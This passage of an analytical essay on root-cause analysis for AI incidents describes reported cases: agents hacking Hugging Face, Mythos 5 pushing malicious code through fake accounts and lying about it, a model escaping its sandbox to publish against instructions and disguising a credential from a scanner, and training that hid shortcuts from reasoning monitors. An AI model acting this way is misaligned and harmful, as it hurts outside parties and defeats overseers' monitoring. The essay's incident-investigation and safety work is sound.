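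The test added to the problem. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Some of these may be impossible. The unsolved tasks were 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that the agents turned to the message board when they were stuck. But impossibility may not be the only cause, because agents also work longer on hard tasks, and OpenAI found that agents with more reasoning effort joined the board more often. OpenAI could separate the two effects by giving agents the same effort on solved and unsolved tasks and comparing how often they joined.

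Many agents also kept going after they had the answer. They had found the test's published paper and code online and concluded that the grader would reject any answer they got without using the intended flaw. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this. Some agents continued attacking Hugging Face for days, even though this could not raise their score.

These findings are consistent, but OpenAI has not reported retraining the model without the rewarded cheating, and it writes only that the reinforcement "may have contributed". Deployment was also part of the cause. When OpenAI ran ExploitGym with the system prompt and harness it uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold, though the tendency may still be in the weights.

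### Replaying an incident through a monitor

A lab can test whether a monitor would have caught an incident by running the saved transcripts through it. The steps are simple:

1. Give the monitor the transcript one step at a time, with only the information it would have had at that moment.
2. Note the first step at which it raises an alert, and how long before the harm this was.
3. Repeat the replay several times, since a monitor that is itself a language model may give different answers.
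4. Run the same monitor on a large sample of ordinary transcripts and count the false alarms.

The lab has to choose whether to replay the incident through the old version of the monitor, which helps explain why the check failed, or through a new version, which shows whether an improvement would have helped.

OpenAI did the second, and concluded that its current monitors would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It also tried its auto-review system, in which a second model examines risky actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments, the system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested.

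These results are encouraging, but there are two reasons to discount them somewhat. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at finding this kind of behaviour when it searched old training records. If the current live monitors were improved in the same way, the replay tests them on an incident that was used to improve them. A fairer test would use an incident that nobody had consulted when building the monitor. OpenAI also doesn't report a false alarm rate, and a monitor that flagged everything would have done just as well on the replay.

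Even if a replay shows that a check would have paged someone, that person might also have failed to act. OpenAI's staff received an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in, and let the run continue. The company now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false positive. For now, people have to order the pause, although CyberScoop describes it as automatic. This rule would probably have stopped the June run, since agents really were scanning the network. But someone who believed that scanning was part of the test could still have called the alert a false positive.

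Anthropic also replayed the incidents from its hacking exercises through several kinds of monitor. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that screen Claude Fable 5 for hacking would have blocked all three incidents that Anthropic studied in depth, and those in Claude Code's automatic mode would have blocked two. Anthropic found that a model's reasoning can mislead a monitor that reads it.

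An investigator can check how the model's written reasoning affects the monitor by running the monitor on each transcript twice, once in full and once with only the model's actions and their results. If the monitor raises an alert only on the shortened version, the reasoning probably kept it from raising one on the full transcript. If it raises an alert only on the full transcript, the monitor depends on the model writing down what it is doing.

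A replay cannot replace a missing test. Anthropic's pre-release evaluations had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted systems. Live monitors might have stopped the attacks, but Anthropic would still have started these exercises without knowing how its models behaved in such a situation.

### A training error that weakened a check

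Monitors that read a model's reasoning work best if the model writes down what it is doing. Training can change whether it does, sometimes by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning as well. The model could then avoid the penalty either by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them.

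*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, words associated with such shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26 per cent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

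For every 100 shortcuts at the start, about 11 were unmentioned. If the number of shortcuts grew by 26 per cent, as the solutions suggest, about 46 of the 126 at the end were unmentioned, roughly four times as many as at the start. A team that only counted suspicious words would have reported a large improvement.

Google also looked at a comparable run in which the reasoning was hidden from whatever applied the penalty. In that run, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to stop mentioning them when its reasoning was visible. Both findings come from small-scale work, and the penalised run was not part of any released model, so the effect could be much larger or smaller in a full training run.

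In the grid of causes, the mistaken penalty goes in the training row, under non-detection. It made an existing check, the monitor, less able to find the model's shortcuts, but it did not teach the model to take them. Anyone who examined only the monitor would have found nothing wrong with it. Training had weakened the user trial of GPT-4o in a similar way.

Some models may also be able to keep things out of their reasoning without such a penalty. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, has more control over what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this control did not yet exist.

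For each monitor on the list, an investigator should find out whether training ever rewarded or penalised the text that the monitor reads. OpenAI's replay benefited from very frank transcripts. One agent that came across the message board called it "clearly infrastructure hacking", and others discussed whether they were allowed to attack Hugging Face. After training with a penalty like Google's, agents might have carried out the same attack but written much less about it.

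## What root cause analysis cannot settle for a trained system

A lab can save its records, repeat its tests and examine every check, and still be unable to say how much of a harm came from the data and how much from the prompt. More work would answer that question in some cases. In others it has no single answer, and a lab that publishes one anyway will mislead people.

### Causes that do harm only together

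Suppose an office assistant has learned from some faulty examples to hand over private details whenever a request sounds urgent. Months later, engineers add a line to the prompt that tells it to treat every message from a manager as urgent. They test all four combinations of data and prompt and count the harmful replies per 100,000 (the numbers are invented):

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
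| Clean data | 1 | 2 |
| Faulty data | 3 | 100 |

The live product uses the new prompt with a model trained on the faulty data. Going back to the old prompt would prevent 97 per cent of its harmful replies, and retraining on clean data would prevent 98 per cent. These figures add up to 195 per cent, so they can't be shares of the blame.

The engineers might instead add the causes in the order they arrived. The faulty data then accounts for 2 extra harmful replies and the prompt for 97. If the prompt had come first, it would have accounted for 1 and the data for 98. The Shapley value, a method from game theory, averages the two orders and gives the data 50 and the prompt 49. Any two causes that are nearly harmless separately would get roughly half each, so the even split is not a finding about this data and this prompt. Of the 99 extra harmful replies, 96 (100 − 3 − 2 + 1) occur only because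 both causes are present, and the table gives no basis for assigning them to either.

A lab can choose a remedy without deciding how much of the harm came from the prompt and how much from the data. It needs the four harm rates, one for each combination of prompt and training set, and some idea of what will change next. Restoring the old prompt is a good way to contain the harm, but prompts change often, so retraining on clean data is the better permanent fix. The main risk is that the lab compares the two prompts and never tests a model trained on the clean data.

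If the lab and a customer who wrote the prompt have to divide the cost of the harm, each one's share depends on what it had promised or should have checked, which no experiment on the model can measure.

The inquiries into Takata's airbags, whose inflators could burst and throw metal fragments at people in the car, also blamed a combination of causes. In 2016 the Independent Testing Coalition, a group of carmakers, identified three: an ammonium nitrate propellant with no drying agent, years of repeated heating in the presence of moisture, and an inflator housing that let the moisture in. The American road safety regulator blamed a combination of age, moisture and changing temperatures. It could still set priorities without assigning each factor a percentage, and it put older cars in hot, humid regions first.

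### Two models from one recipe

Knott's engineers could measure hundreds of brackets from one machine to see how much they varied. A lab usually trains a large model only once, so it can't see how much the results would vary between runs, even though chance affects them through the starting weights, the order of the examples and, in reinforcement learning, the model's random attempts at each task.

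Two models trained in the same way may perform alike on ordinary tests and still differ in the behaviour under investigation. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2020) trained 100 copies of BERT, an early Google language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in their random choices, and all scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent on the standard test. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor", their scores ranged from 0 to 66 per cent. BERT is tiny by today's standards, so large models may not vary as much.

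Variation between training runs can make a removal test misleading. Suppose a training method produces a fault in three runs out of ten, and in one out of ten once engineers remove some suspect data. The data triples the fault rate, but engineers who train one model with it and one without have only a 27 per cent chance of seeing the fault in the first model alone. There is a 66 per cent chance that both models have the fault or neither does, and a 7 per cent chance that only the model without the suspect data has it, which would wrongly suggest that removing the data caused the fault. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance, the engineers would need about 60 runs on each side.

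No lab will train 120 frontier models to explain one incident, so labs have to repeat runs on a smaller model or repeat only the last stage of training. Starting both of the runs being compared from the same late checkpoint also helps, because they then share most of their random choices.

If three in ten training runs with the same method produce a dangerous model, repeating the runs can't explain why a particular model was one of the three. The cause may be chance. A lab should be allowed to report that, provided it also reports the rate, because a method that produces dangerous models this often needs correcting even if chance explains the latest one. This limit doesn't apply to tests of prompts, tools and servers, because the weights stay the same in those tests.

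### What Mythos 5 wrote about its target

An investigator could also ask the model why it acted as it did. The most thorough study of such answers is about an attack by Claude Mythos 5 during hacking exercises at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the UK AISI ran seven models through 122 attempts at two simulated networks between 25 and 28 July 2026. In ten of the attempts, models took 19 forbidden actions on the real internet, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. No customer was using the models, but the people they targeted were real. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the institute had deliberately provided internet access, as it normally did at the time, and the usual safeguards against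 hacking were off.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 failed to get into its target by the permitted means and concluded that the target downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. It submitted a malicious change to a project there that was unrelated to the exercise, then used fake accounts to press the person in charge of the project to accept it. When an outside programmer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called the code an "honest mistake", pretended to correct it and tried to add it again. The change was never added to the project, and the institute found no real harm.

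In its reasoning, Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas" in the exercise. In August, the institute was not yet sure "when the agent understood it was taking real world action", as quoted in Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how clarifying Mythos 5's context affected its actions and answers. When an agent's history becomes too long for the model to read, the harness replaces it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change, replaced misleading words such as "personas", and then added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the account was older than the exercise and that the attack would affect real people. They gave the model each version and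 either let it continue for up to 50 turns, with another model simulating the internet, or asked it a question.

With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to say more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. With all 16, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3 to 31 per cent. An investigator who had only asked Mythos 5 about the attack would have expected it to stop much sooner.

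The models' answers also depended on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in circumstances where they had said yes. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did. Mentioning harm may invite a cautious answer, so part of the inconsistency may come from the wording.

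In one experiment, the researchers kept all 16 clarifications in place and questioned Mythos 5 after every turn. The longer it had been attacking, the more often it answered that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had another model judge whether anything Mythos 5 had seen along the way justified this change. The new evidence pointed against any connection between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 of 25 runs, pointed neither way in six, and supported a connection in only one, so Mythos 5's answers had mostly moved against the evidence.

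Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for its answers. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of justification that they considered clearly invalid, all of which favoured the view that the maintainer was simulated. The most common, in about 90 per cent of answers, was that the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, though many human programmers keep such a file. In 12 per cent of answers, Mythos 5 cited the date, 2026, as a sign that the surroundings were artificial, although it was in fact 2026.

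A written record can mislead even when the model under investigation did not write it. Labs often show a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. In the replays with summaries, between 15 and 45 per cent of transcripts, depending on the model, contained a refusal to continue. Järviniemi and colleagues think the refusals came from the model that writes the summaries. Someone who read only the summaries might have concluded that the attacking model itself had refused to continue.

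Models may also deny what they did. Constantin (2026) writes in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that all five models cheated in cybersecurity tests the institute had reported earlier that month, and that most would not admit it when asked.

A model's account of its behaviour can still be useful. Järviniemi and colleagues write that they could not have analysed the incident without the written reasoning. But an investigator should treat the account as one more behaviour to measure, by asking in several wordings and at several points in the transcript, then comparing the answers with what the model does when someone changes the facts. If they disagree, the model's actions are the better guide to what it will do next.

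### Two investigations of one attack

Anthropic and the institute each published an analysis of the attack on 23 October. Both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they compared and that facts about the victims hardly affected it once the attack was under way.

Anthropic also replayed the run from a point before the attack began. Radar Digital's *Mythos 5 acted without authorization in 9 of 43 AISI tests* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 started the attack in 83 per cent of these replays, but in 13 per cent when the researchers had inserted remarks about harm to real people into its earlier reasoning. Once it had started, it stopped on its own only 2 per cent of the time. Telling it that the developers were real and the approach wrong raised this to 5 per cent.

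The institute's result of no stops in 25 runs fits that last figure well, since a model that stops 5 per cent of the time would go 25 runs without stopping about 28 per cent of the time. But the institute began its replays after Mythos 5 had already posted a trap on the project's page, so its results can't show whether the same evidence would have worked sooner. Anthropic started from an earlier point, and its results suggest that the evidence might have worked then, at least if the warning appeared in the model's own reasoning, where a model may take it more seriously than a fact in a summary.

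The investigators differ over why newer models behave better. In Anthropic's replays, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and an internal research model started the attack between 0 and 13 per cent of the time. The institute also built 100 other simulated exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
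| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic suggests that better alignment training may have helped, as XenoSpectrum notes. The institute can't rule out that the newer Claude models behaved well because they suspected a test of their alignment. They raised this possibility much more often than Mythos 5, which did so in only 2 per cent of runs. (When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, 45 per cent of its answers identified such a test, which is another case of a question producing an answer the model had rarely reached by itself.)

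GPT-6 Astra's result may be skewed in the other direction. The model correctly wrote in 89 per cent of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and this may have made it more willing to attack. A model can therefore look worse than it is when it suspects that its environment is fake, and better when it suspects an alignment test. On this evidence, the institute is right not to credit training for the improvement. Its finding about Mythos 5 is firmer, because that model seldom suspected a fake environment or an alignment test in the replays.

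The agreement between the two reports is somewhat weaker evidence than it would be if the investigators had worked independently, because they shared findings along the way. The investigators are also passing the transcripts to METR for a separate review. The institute had no information about how Anthropic trained the model, so it could only hypothesise that training had favoured reasoning that lets a model finish its task. Anthropic has the training records, but it had already looked for a single root cause of such reasoning in an earlier incident and had not found one.

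### Where to stop asking why

In August, Willison wrote that it was the institute "who accidentally attacked other companies". The October study treats Mythos 5 as the attacker. Both descriptions are accurate, and each leads investigators to ask a different series of "why" questions.

An investigator who started from the institute would ask about the test conditions, which UK AISI's *Incident Report* calls "deliberately permissive". The exercises also contained mistakes. In some, the instructions ruled out the network that the intended solution needed, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs with such instructions. An investigator who started from the model would ask about its biased reasoning and then about its training. Neither line of questioning has an obvious stopping point. For example, the institute might have kept internet access on because removing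 it made the tests less realistic, and someone could then ask why the institute had put realism before containment.

Safety researchers have criticised root cause analysis for years. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that a chain of events can always be traced further back, and that investigators tend to stop when the evidence runs out or when they reach a familiar cause they know how to fix. She also points out that accidents can happen even when every component works as intended, because of how the components interact. OpenAI's GPT-4o update partly fits this description, since several of its changes had looked beneficial when tested alone. Leveson recommends that investigators identify everyone who was supposed to keep the system within safe limits, up to managers and regulators, and ask why their decisions seemed reasonable at the time.

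Alan Card's *The problem with '5 whys'* (2017) argues that the technique leads a team to follow a single causal path, gives different teams different causes, and favours the most distant cause even when a nearer one would be easier to address. Card criticises a popular teaching example, in which staff protect the stone of a Washington monument by turning on its lights later in the evening. In the story, the lights attract insects, which attract spiders, which attract birds, whose droppings require constant washing that damages the stone. Much of this is wrong. Even if it were right, a team could have asked why washing damaged the stone and changed the cleaning method instead.

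*The problem with root cause analysis* (Peerally, Carr, Waring and Dixon-Woods, 2017) describes how hospitals have used the method since borrowing it from industry. The name encourages people to look for one cause. Investigations often lead to weak remedies, and they tend to stay inside a single organisation, although patients pass through several.

The three branches used by car suppliers answer some of these objections. They require at least three chains, and Nexteer lets each one split, so a team that follows the method properly can't end with one root cause. The non-detection branch also makes the team look at controls as well as events, which is part of what Leveson wants. The systemic branch answers the objections least well, because the team uses it to explain why the organisation allowed the causes and so tends not to look beyond that organisation. In the July attack, Anthropic had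 trained the model, the institute had built the exercises, and Mythos 5 had got round GitHub's checks on new accounts. A report by any one of these organisations would probably leave out something that only another could change.

Investigators still have to choose where to stop tracing causes. Testing each link in a causal chain shows that the link is real, but not that it is the last one worth following. A lab could at least state why it ended each chain where it did, for example because the records ran out, another company controlled the next cause, or going further would not have changed the correction. An outsider who thinks the lab stopped too early could then dispute that specific reason.

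In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), UK AISI treats the model's alignment as one contributing cause, though it would have been convenient to blame the model alone. The institute also insists that test environments must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected.

### Tests with a known answer

In a real incident nobody can look up the right answer afterwards. Researchers therefore also test investigators on models with a planted fault.

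Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*. They gave a model invented documents about the quirks of the reward models that score an AI's answers, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those quirks and conceal that it was doing so. Four teams had three days to find this hidden objective. Three teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found it. Between them, they studied the model's internal activity, tricked it into revealing information and searched the data. The fourth team could only exchange messages with the model and did not find the objective.

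Access to the weights and data almost certainly helped. But there were only four teams, and the fourth may have been less skilled or less lucky. The exercise also can't separate the value of the weights from the value of the data, since each team had both or neither. That would take two more groups of teams, one with only the weights and one with only the data.

*AuditBench* (2026) has a much larger sample but uses an AI agent as the investigator. It implanted hidden behaviours in 56 models, trained the models not to disclose them, and gave the agent different sets of tools. The agent did best with tools that needed no access to the weights, especially those that used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for examining a model's internal activity sometimes helped. But several tools that had worked well on their own helped the agent little, which suggests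 that it used their output poorly.

The newer result is consistent with the earlier exercise. The successful human teams had the training data as well as the weights, and the data may have helped them more than the weights did. They may also have been better than the agent at interpreting internal activity. The newer result is fairly encouraging for outside investigators, because customers and government testers can usually send a model as many prompts as they like.

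The agent found the planted behaviour much more easily in models trained on invented documents than in models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and stronger training against confessing made the search harder still. Marks and colleagues had also used invented documents, so their teams may have had one of the easier cases. A real fault often comes from rewarded behaviour rather than from documents that describe it, although a lab would not normally have trained its model to hide the fault.

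These exercises also test only part of an investigation. A team can discover that a model flatters its scorer without learning which data or reward caused this. The test models also have one deliberate fault each, while Mythos 5 may have several weak ones. A harder and more useful exercise would plant a data fault and a prompt fault that cause harm only in combination, train several copies of the model, and give the teams a few of the misleading alerts and incomplete records that real investigators face.

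## Correcting the causes and showing that the correction works

A lab can correct a fault without knowing how much each cause contributed, but it has to change something on every branch of the investigation. If it retrains the model but keeps the evaluation that missed the fault, the next fault of that kind will reach users. If it only adds an evaluation, it will keep producing faulty models and finding the faults late. Neither change helps much if a manager in a hurry can still overrule a bad result. Jaw, a practitioner who blogs about Japanese quality methods, tells teams to choose an action for each root cause, including the cause of the missed check.

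After its models broke into outside systems, Anthropic made changes on all three branches. On the occurrence branch, it is removing practice tasks that reward cheating and adding tasks that reward stopping at a legitimate obstacle. On the non-detection branch, it has added monitors that halt a run if the model probes its sandbox (the closed environment it runs in) and a pre-release test with a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution. On the systemic branch, it has set requirements for outside firms that run unreleased models without hacking safeguards. Anthropic had also chosen the more usable version of Mythos 5 despite slightly worse alignment results, and it writes that it "won't accept this sort of compromise" in more powerful models. That is only a promise, and it is harder to check than the rule OpenAI adopted after the GPT-4o update, under which a personality problem can block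 a launch.

### What each repair removes

Some repairs remove a cause, while others only stop it from doing harm.

| Repair | What it removes | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain without the faulty data or reward | The cause, in models trained from then on | The fault in models already trained |
| Fix or delete faulty practice tasks | The reward for cheating on those tasks | Faulty tasks that nobody has found |
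| Add training that rewards the right behaviour | Some of the tendency | Whatever produced the tendency |
| Change the prompt or harness | The cause, if it was in the prompt or harness | Any tendency in the weights |
| Add an evaluation or monitor | A gap in the checks | The tendency, though a monitor may block some of the harm |
| Tighten the release rules | A manager's freedom to overrule a warning | The model's behaviour |

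Changing the prompt corrected the problem with word limits in Claude Code because the prompt had caused it. OpenAI's prompt instruction about goblins in GPT-5.5 only hid the habit, which was in the model's weights.

Safeguards around a model, such as a product prompt and harness, can work very well where they apply, as OpenAI's did in its preliminary experiments on ExploitGym. But OpenAI uses lighter, generic prompts when it evaluates research models, so these safeguards were missing in the tests where the agents did harm. OpenAI is therefore also changing its training. It plans to use severity thresholds to decide whether staff must contain a bad behaviour at once, correct it during the training run, or correct it before the next one.

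A lab should also test a fix for side effects as carefully as it tests for the fault. Anthropic left its early alignment tasks out of Mythos 5 partly because they seemed to make the model lazy, but it now doubts that they were particularly to blame.

### When containment may end

Car suppliers test a correction before full production (D5) and again in use (D6). Jaw would keep the containment in place until the correction passes the second test.

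An AI lab can't follow that advice exactly if its containment is a prompt or a filter, because the containment may itself be keeping the fault rate down. The lab first has to test the corrected model without the containment in a closed environment. If the result is good, it can lift the containment for a small share of users, compare their fault rate with everyone else's, and then lift it for the rest. If the possible harm is severe, the lab may prefer to keep the containment permanently, in which case someone has to be responsible for it and test it like any other safeguard.

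Anthropic's engineers lifted a containment too early in August 2025, when they removed the workaround for the bug that dropped likely words.

### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose a lab runs *n* trials of the corrected model and sees no fault. If the true fault rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

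(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the lab therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a fault. If one fault turns up, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the lab needs about 47,000 trials in total with no second fault. At two cents each, 30,000 chat replies cost $600. If the fault appears only in long agent runs that cost $50 each, 30,000 trials cost $1.5 million.

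The bound also holds only if the lab tests once. Suppose engineers try ten corrections, all of which leave the rate at exactly 1 in 10,000, and give each one 30,000 trials. Each has a 5 per cent chance of a clean result, so the chance that at least one looks like a success is 40 per cent. The engineers should retest any correction that looks successful, using new trials.

The most doubtful assumption is that the trials resemble real use. Suppose the fault arises only when two instructions conflict, which happens in 1 per cent of real tasks but only 0.1 per cent of the trials, or 30 of the 30,000. If the model handles all 30 correctly, the lab can conclude only that it fails in fewer than about 10 per cent of conflicts. The failure rate in real use could therefore be as high as 1 in 1,000 tasks, ten times the figure the lab thought it had ruled out.

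One remedy is to replay real conversations with the new model. OpenAI's forecasts from such replays were off by a median factor of 1.5. Agents are harder to replay because their tools act on a changing world. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools, and gives it the saved code and a database of real tool responses. With this help, the simulated runs became almost impossible to tell from real ones.

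Testers can also run trials only on the conflicts. If conflicts make up 1 per cent of real tasks and cause all the failures, a failure rate below 1 per cent in conflicts puts the overall rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing this takes 300 trials without a failure, instead of 30,000. The lab should run the uncorrected model on the same trials, because if it passes them too, they are not evidence that the correction works.

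### A pull request against instructions

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a fault in a model built to work alone for very long periods. During limited internal use, OpenAI told the model to work on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and to post its results only to Slack, the company's chat service. Under the contest's own instructions, entrants submit results as a pull request, a proposed change to the project's public code on GitHub. Where earlier models had given up, this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, got out, and opened the pull request.

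OpenAI quickly closed the request, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. The disclosure did little harm and arguably helped the contest, but a model that publishes a good idea against instructions could also publish a customer's secrets.

On another task, the model split up an access credential so that a security scanner would not recognise it. OpenAI paused internal access to the model, which was its containment, and then made four changes:

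- It built new evaluations from the incidents.
- It trained the model to remember instructions better, having found that its models forgot them over long runs.
- It added a monitor that reads the whole run and can pause it.
- It made long runs easier for users to inspect and control.

The training addresses why the problem occurred, and the evaluations and the monitor address why it wasn't detected. None of the four changes is clearly systemic, as a rule on who may give a persistent model a new kind of task would be.

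To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged all those they missed to be of low severity. It gives no counts. It notes that the model does not misbehave in every replay, partly because the reconstructed environments are imperfect, so the correction may not be the reason a replay shows no misbehaviour. Even 20 replays without a missed action would show only that the rate of misses is below about 14 per cent.

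The severity ratings are also open to question. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. FMEA teams rate severity by the effect a failure could have, and by that standard this was a serious fault that happened to do no harm.

OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards for several weeks. This is useful evidence from deployment, but its strength depends on how often people gave the model conflicting instructions in those weeks.

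### Mapping what the tests cover

OpenAI's Model Spec already covered this situation. It says that an explicit instruction from the user outranks one the model finds in its task material, and that the model should ask before doing something costly or irreversible. A verification engineer who has spent decades testing computer chips and self-driving cars noticed that OpenAI's account of the incident doesn't mention these rules. The engineer then checked the test prompts OpenAI has published for the Model Spec and found 47 for the general rule on conflicting instructions. There were none for the clause that decided this case, which covers when a user implicitly gives authority to material the model reads, or for the clauses on side effects and confirming irreversible actions.

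This is a fair criticism of the public tests, but OpenAI has others. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the public set as 596 text-only, mostly simple prompts for 225 clauses, and says that OpenAI measures the behaviour of agents with other, internal evaluations. Those may have included the clause missing from the public set. But OpenAI says its existing evaluations did not capture these failures, and it has not explained whether they lacked a test for this clause or had one that was too short or too easy. GPT-5.4 Thinking complied with the Model Spec on 87 per cent of the public prompts, but that average would not have exposed the gap because none of the prompts tested this clause.

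Writing tests for every clause in a specification is feasible. *SpecEval* (2025), an outside audit of several models, used another model to generate prompts for each statement in the developers' published specifications.

In Foretellix's *V&V takes on “Pacing the frontier”* (2026), the engineer proposes a coverage map, a method from chip and vehicle testing. The testers list the features of a situation that might matter, such as where an instruction came from, whether the action is reversible and how far into the run the conflict arises. Every combination becomes a cell in the map, and testers generate varied scenarios for each cell. Here is a small map with invented results, where each entry counts the runs in which the model disobeyed the user:

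| Source of the conflicting instruction, and type of action | Early in the run | Late in the run |
|---|---|---|
| Task material, reversible | 0 of 300 | 2 of 300 |
| Task material, irreversible | 0 of 300 | 9 of 300 |
| Unrelated web page, reversible | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Unrelated web page, irreversible | 1 of 300 | Not tested |

The failure rate is 0.6 per cent overall but 3 per cent in the cell that resembles the pull request. The untested cell stays in the map as a known risk. Replaying the original incident would have tested only one case in one cell.

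To correct the fault, the lab would go back to a checkpoint from before it appeared, train on examples for the weak cells, and test every cell. It would then repeat the long reinforcement learning stage, which may undo the correction, and test again. The final test needs scenarios that the model has not seen in training. Foretellix also recommends testing the model without its monitor, the monitor on recorded violations, and both together. If the two are only tested together, a good monitor can hide that the model has become worse.

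The engineer admits to arguing by analogy, and the analogy is limited because a car's software, unlike some AI models, does not try to work out whether it is being tested. Foretellix recommends the method for models that are already mostly aligned, and regards a model that actively tries to defeat its tests as a much harder problem. The map also contains only features that someone has thought of. Before the Hugging Face incident, few testers would have included a way for agents to leave one another notes. Foretellix proposes adding a new feature to the map after each such incident, which helps only with later cases.

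### Anthropic's retest

Anthropic built new simulations in addition to using replays. In one, the model faced a hacking exercise that it could solve only by going outside the permitted systems. Anthropic counted how many of 150 runs included at least one severely harmful act, such as planting malicious software or breaking into a third party's system. In another, Anthropic gave models ordinary programming work that they could not finish without probing or breaking their sandbox.

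| Model | Severely harmful act in the hacking exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 are clearly better than Mythos 5, the model in the worst incident. But in the hacking exercise they did no better than Opus 4.6 and 4.7, so the newer training may have undone whatever was unusual about Mythos 5 without reducing the older tendency. Anthropic warns against using these figures to rank the models exactly, because the results depend on the setup of the AI system that runs the simulations.

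That system tries to provoke bad behaviour, so the rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. Anthropic also doesn't know how often real users create such conditions. In every harmful run, the model had expressed the correct belief that the situation was in some way fake. A better-behaved model might act the same way in an unconvincing simulation and stop in a real system, but the original incidents are a good reason not to assume this.

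The zero for Mythos 5.1 is the most encouraging figure in the table. If it also comes from 150 runs, the true rate in that simulation could still be 2 per cent. And because the newer models differ from Mythos 5 in many ways, the table can't show which correction worked. The two training runs that Anthropic continued from one Mythos 5 checkpoint are better evidence that the added alignment tasks helped, though there was only one run per condition.

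### Other models with the same cause

According to *Eight Disciplines 8D*, a guide from the American Society for Quality, the seventh step of 8D should prevent "all similar problems". For a lab, this means finding every model that might share the cause. Anthropic's simulations help by showing which other models have the same symptom. But a model can share the cause without yet showing the symptom, so the lab also needs records of which models learned from the same reward signal, practice tasks or data, or from text that an affected model wrote. The search has to include models still in training, as OpenAI learned with GPT-5.5.

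After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI reviewed millions of records from past training and test runs. It also plans to run alignment evaluations on models it never releases, including "teachers", whose output it uses to train other models. A fault in a teacher could spread to several products even if no customer used the teacher.

Labs also have to extend a correction to every place where a model runs. OpenAI had put its long-running model back into use with the new monitor several weeks before 20 July, but it was not monitoring the agents' reasoning in the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in that month. OpenAI now aims to monitor every workload in which a model can use tools.

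## What incident reports say about causes, and who may check them

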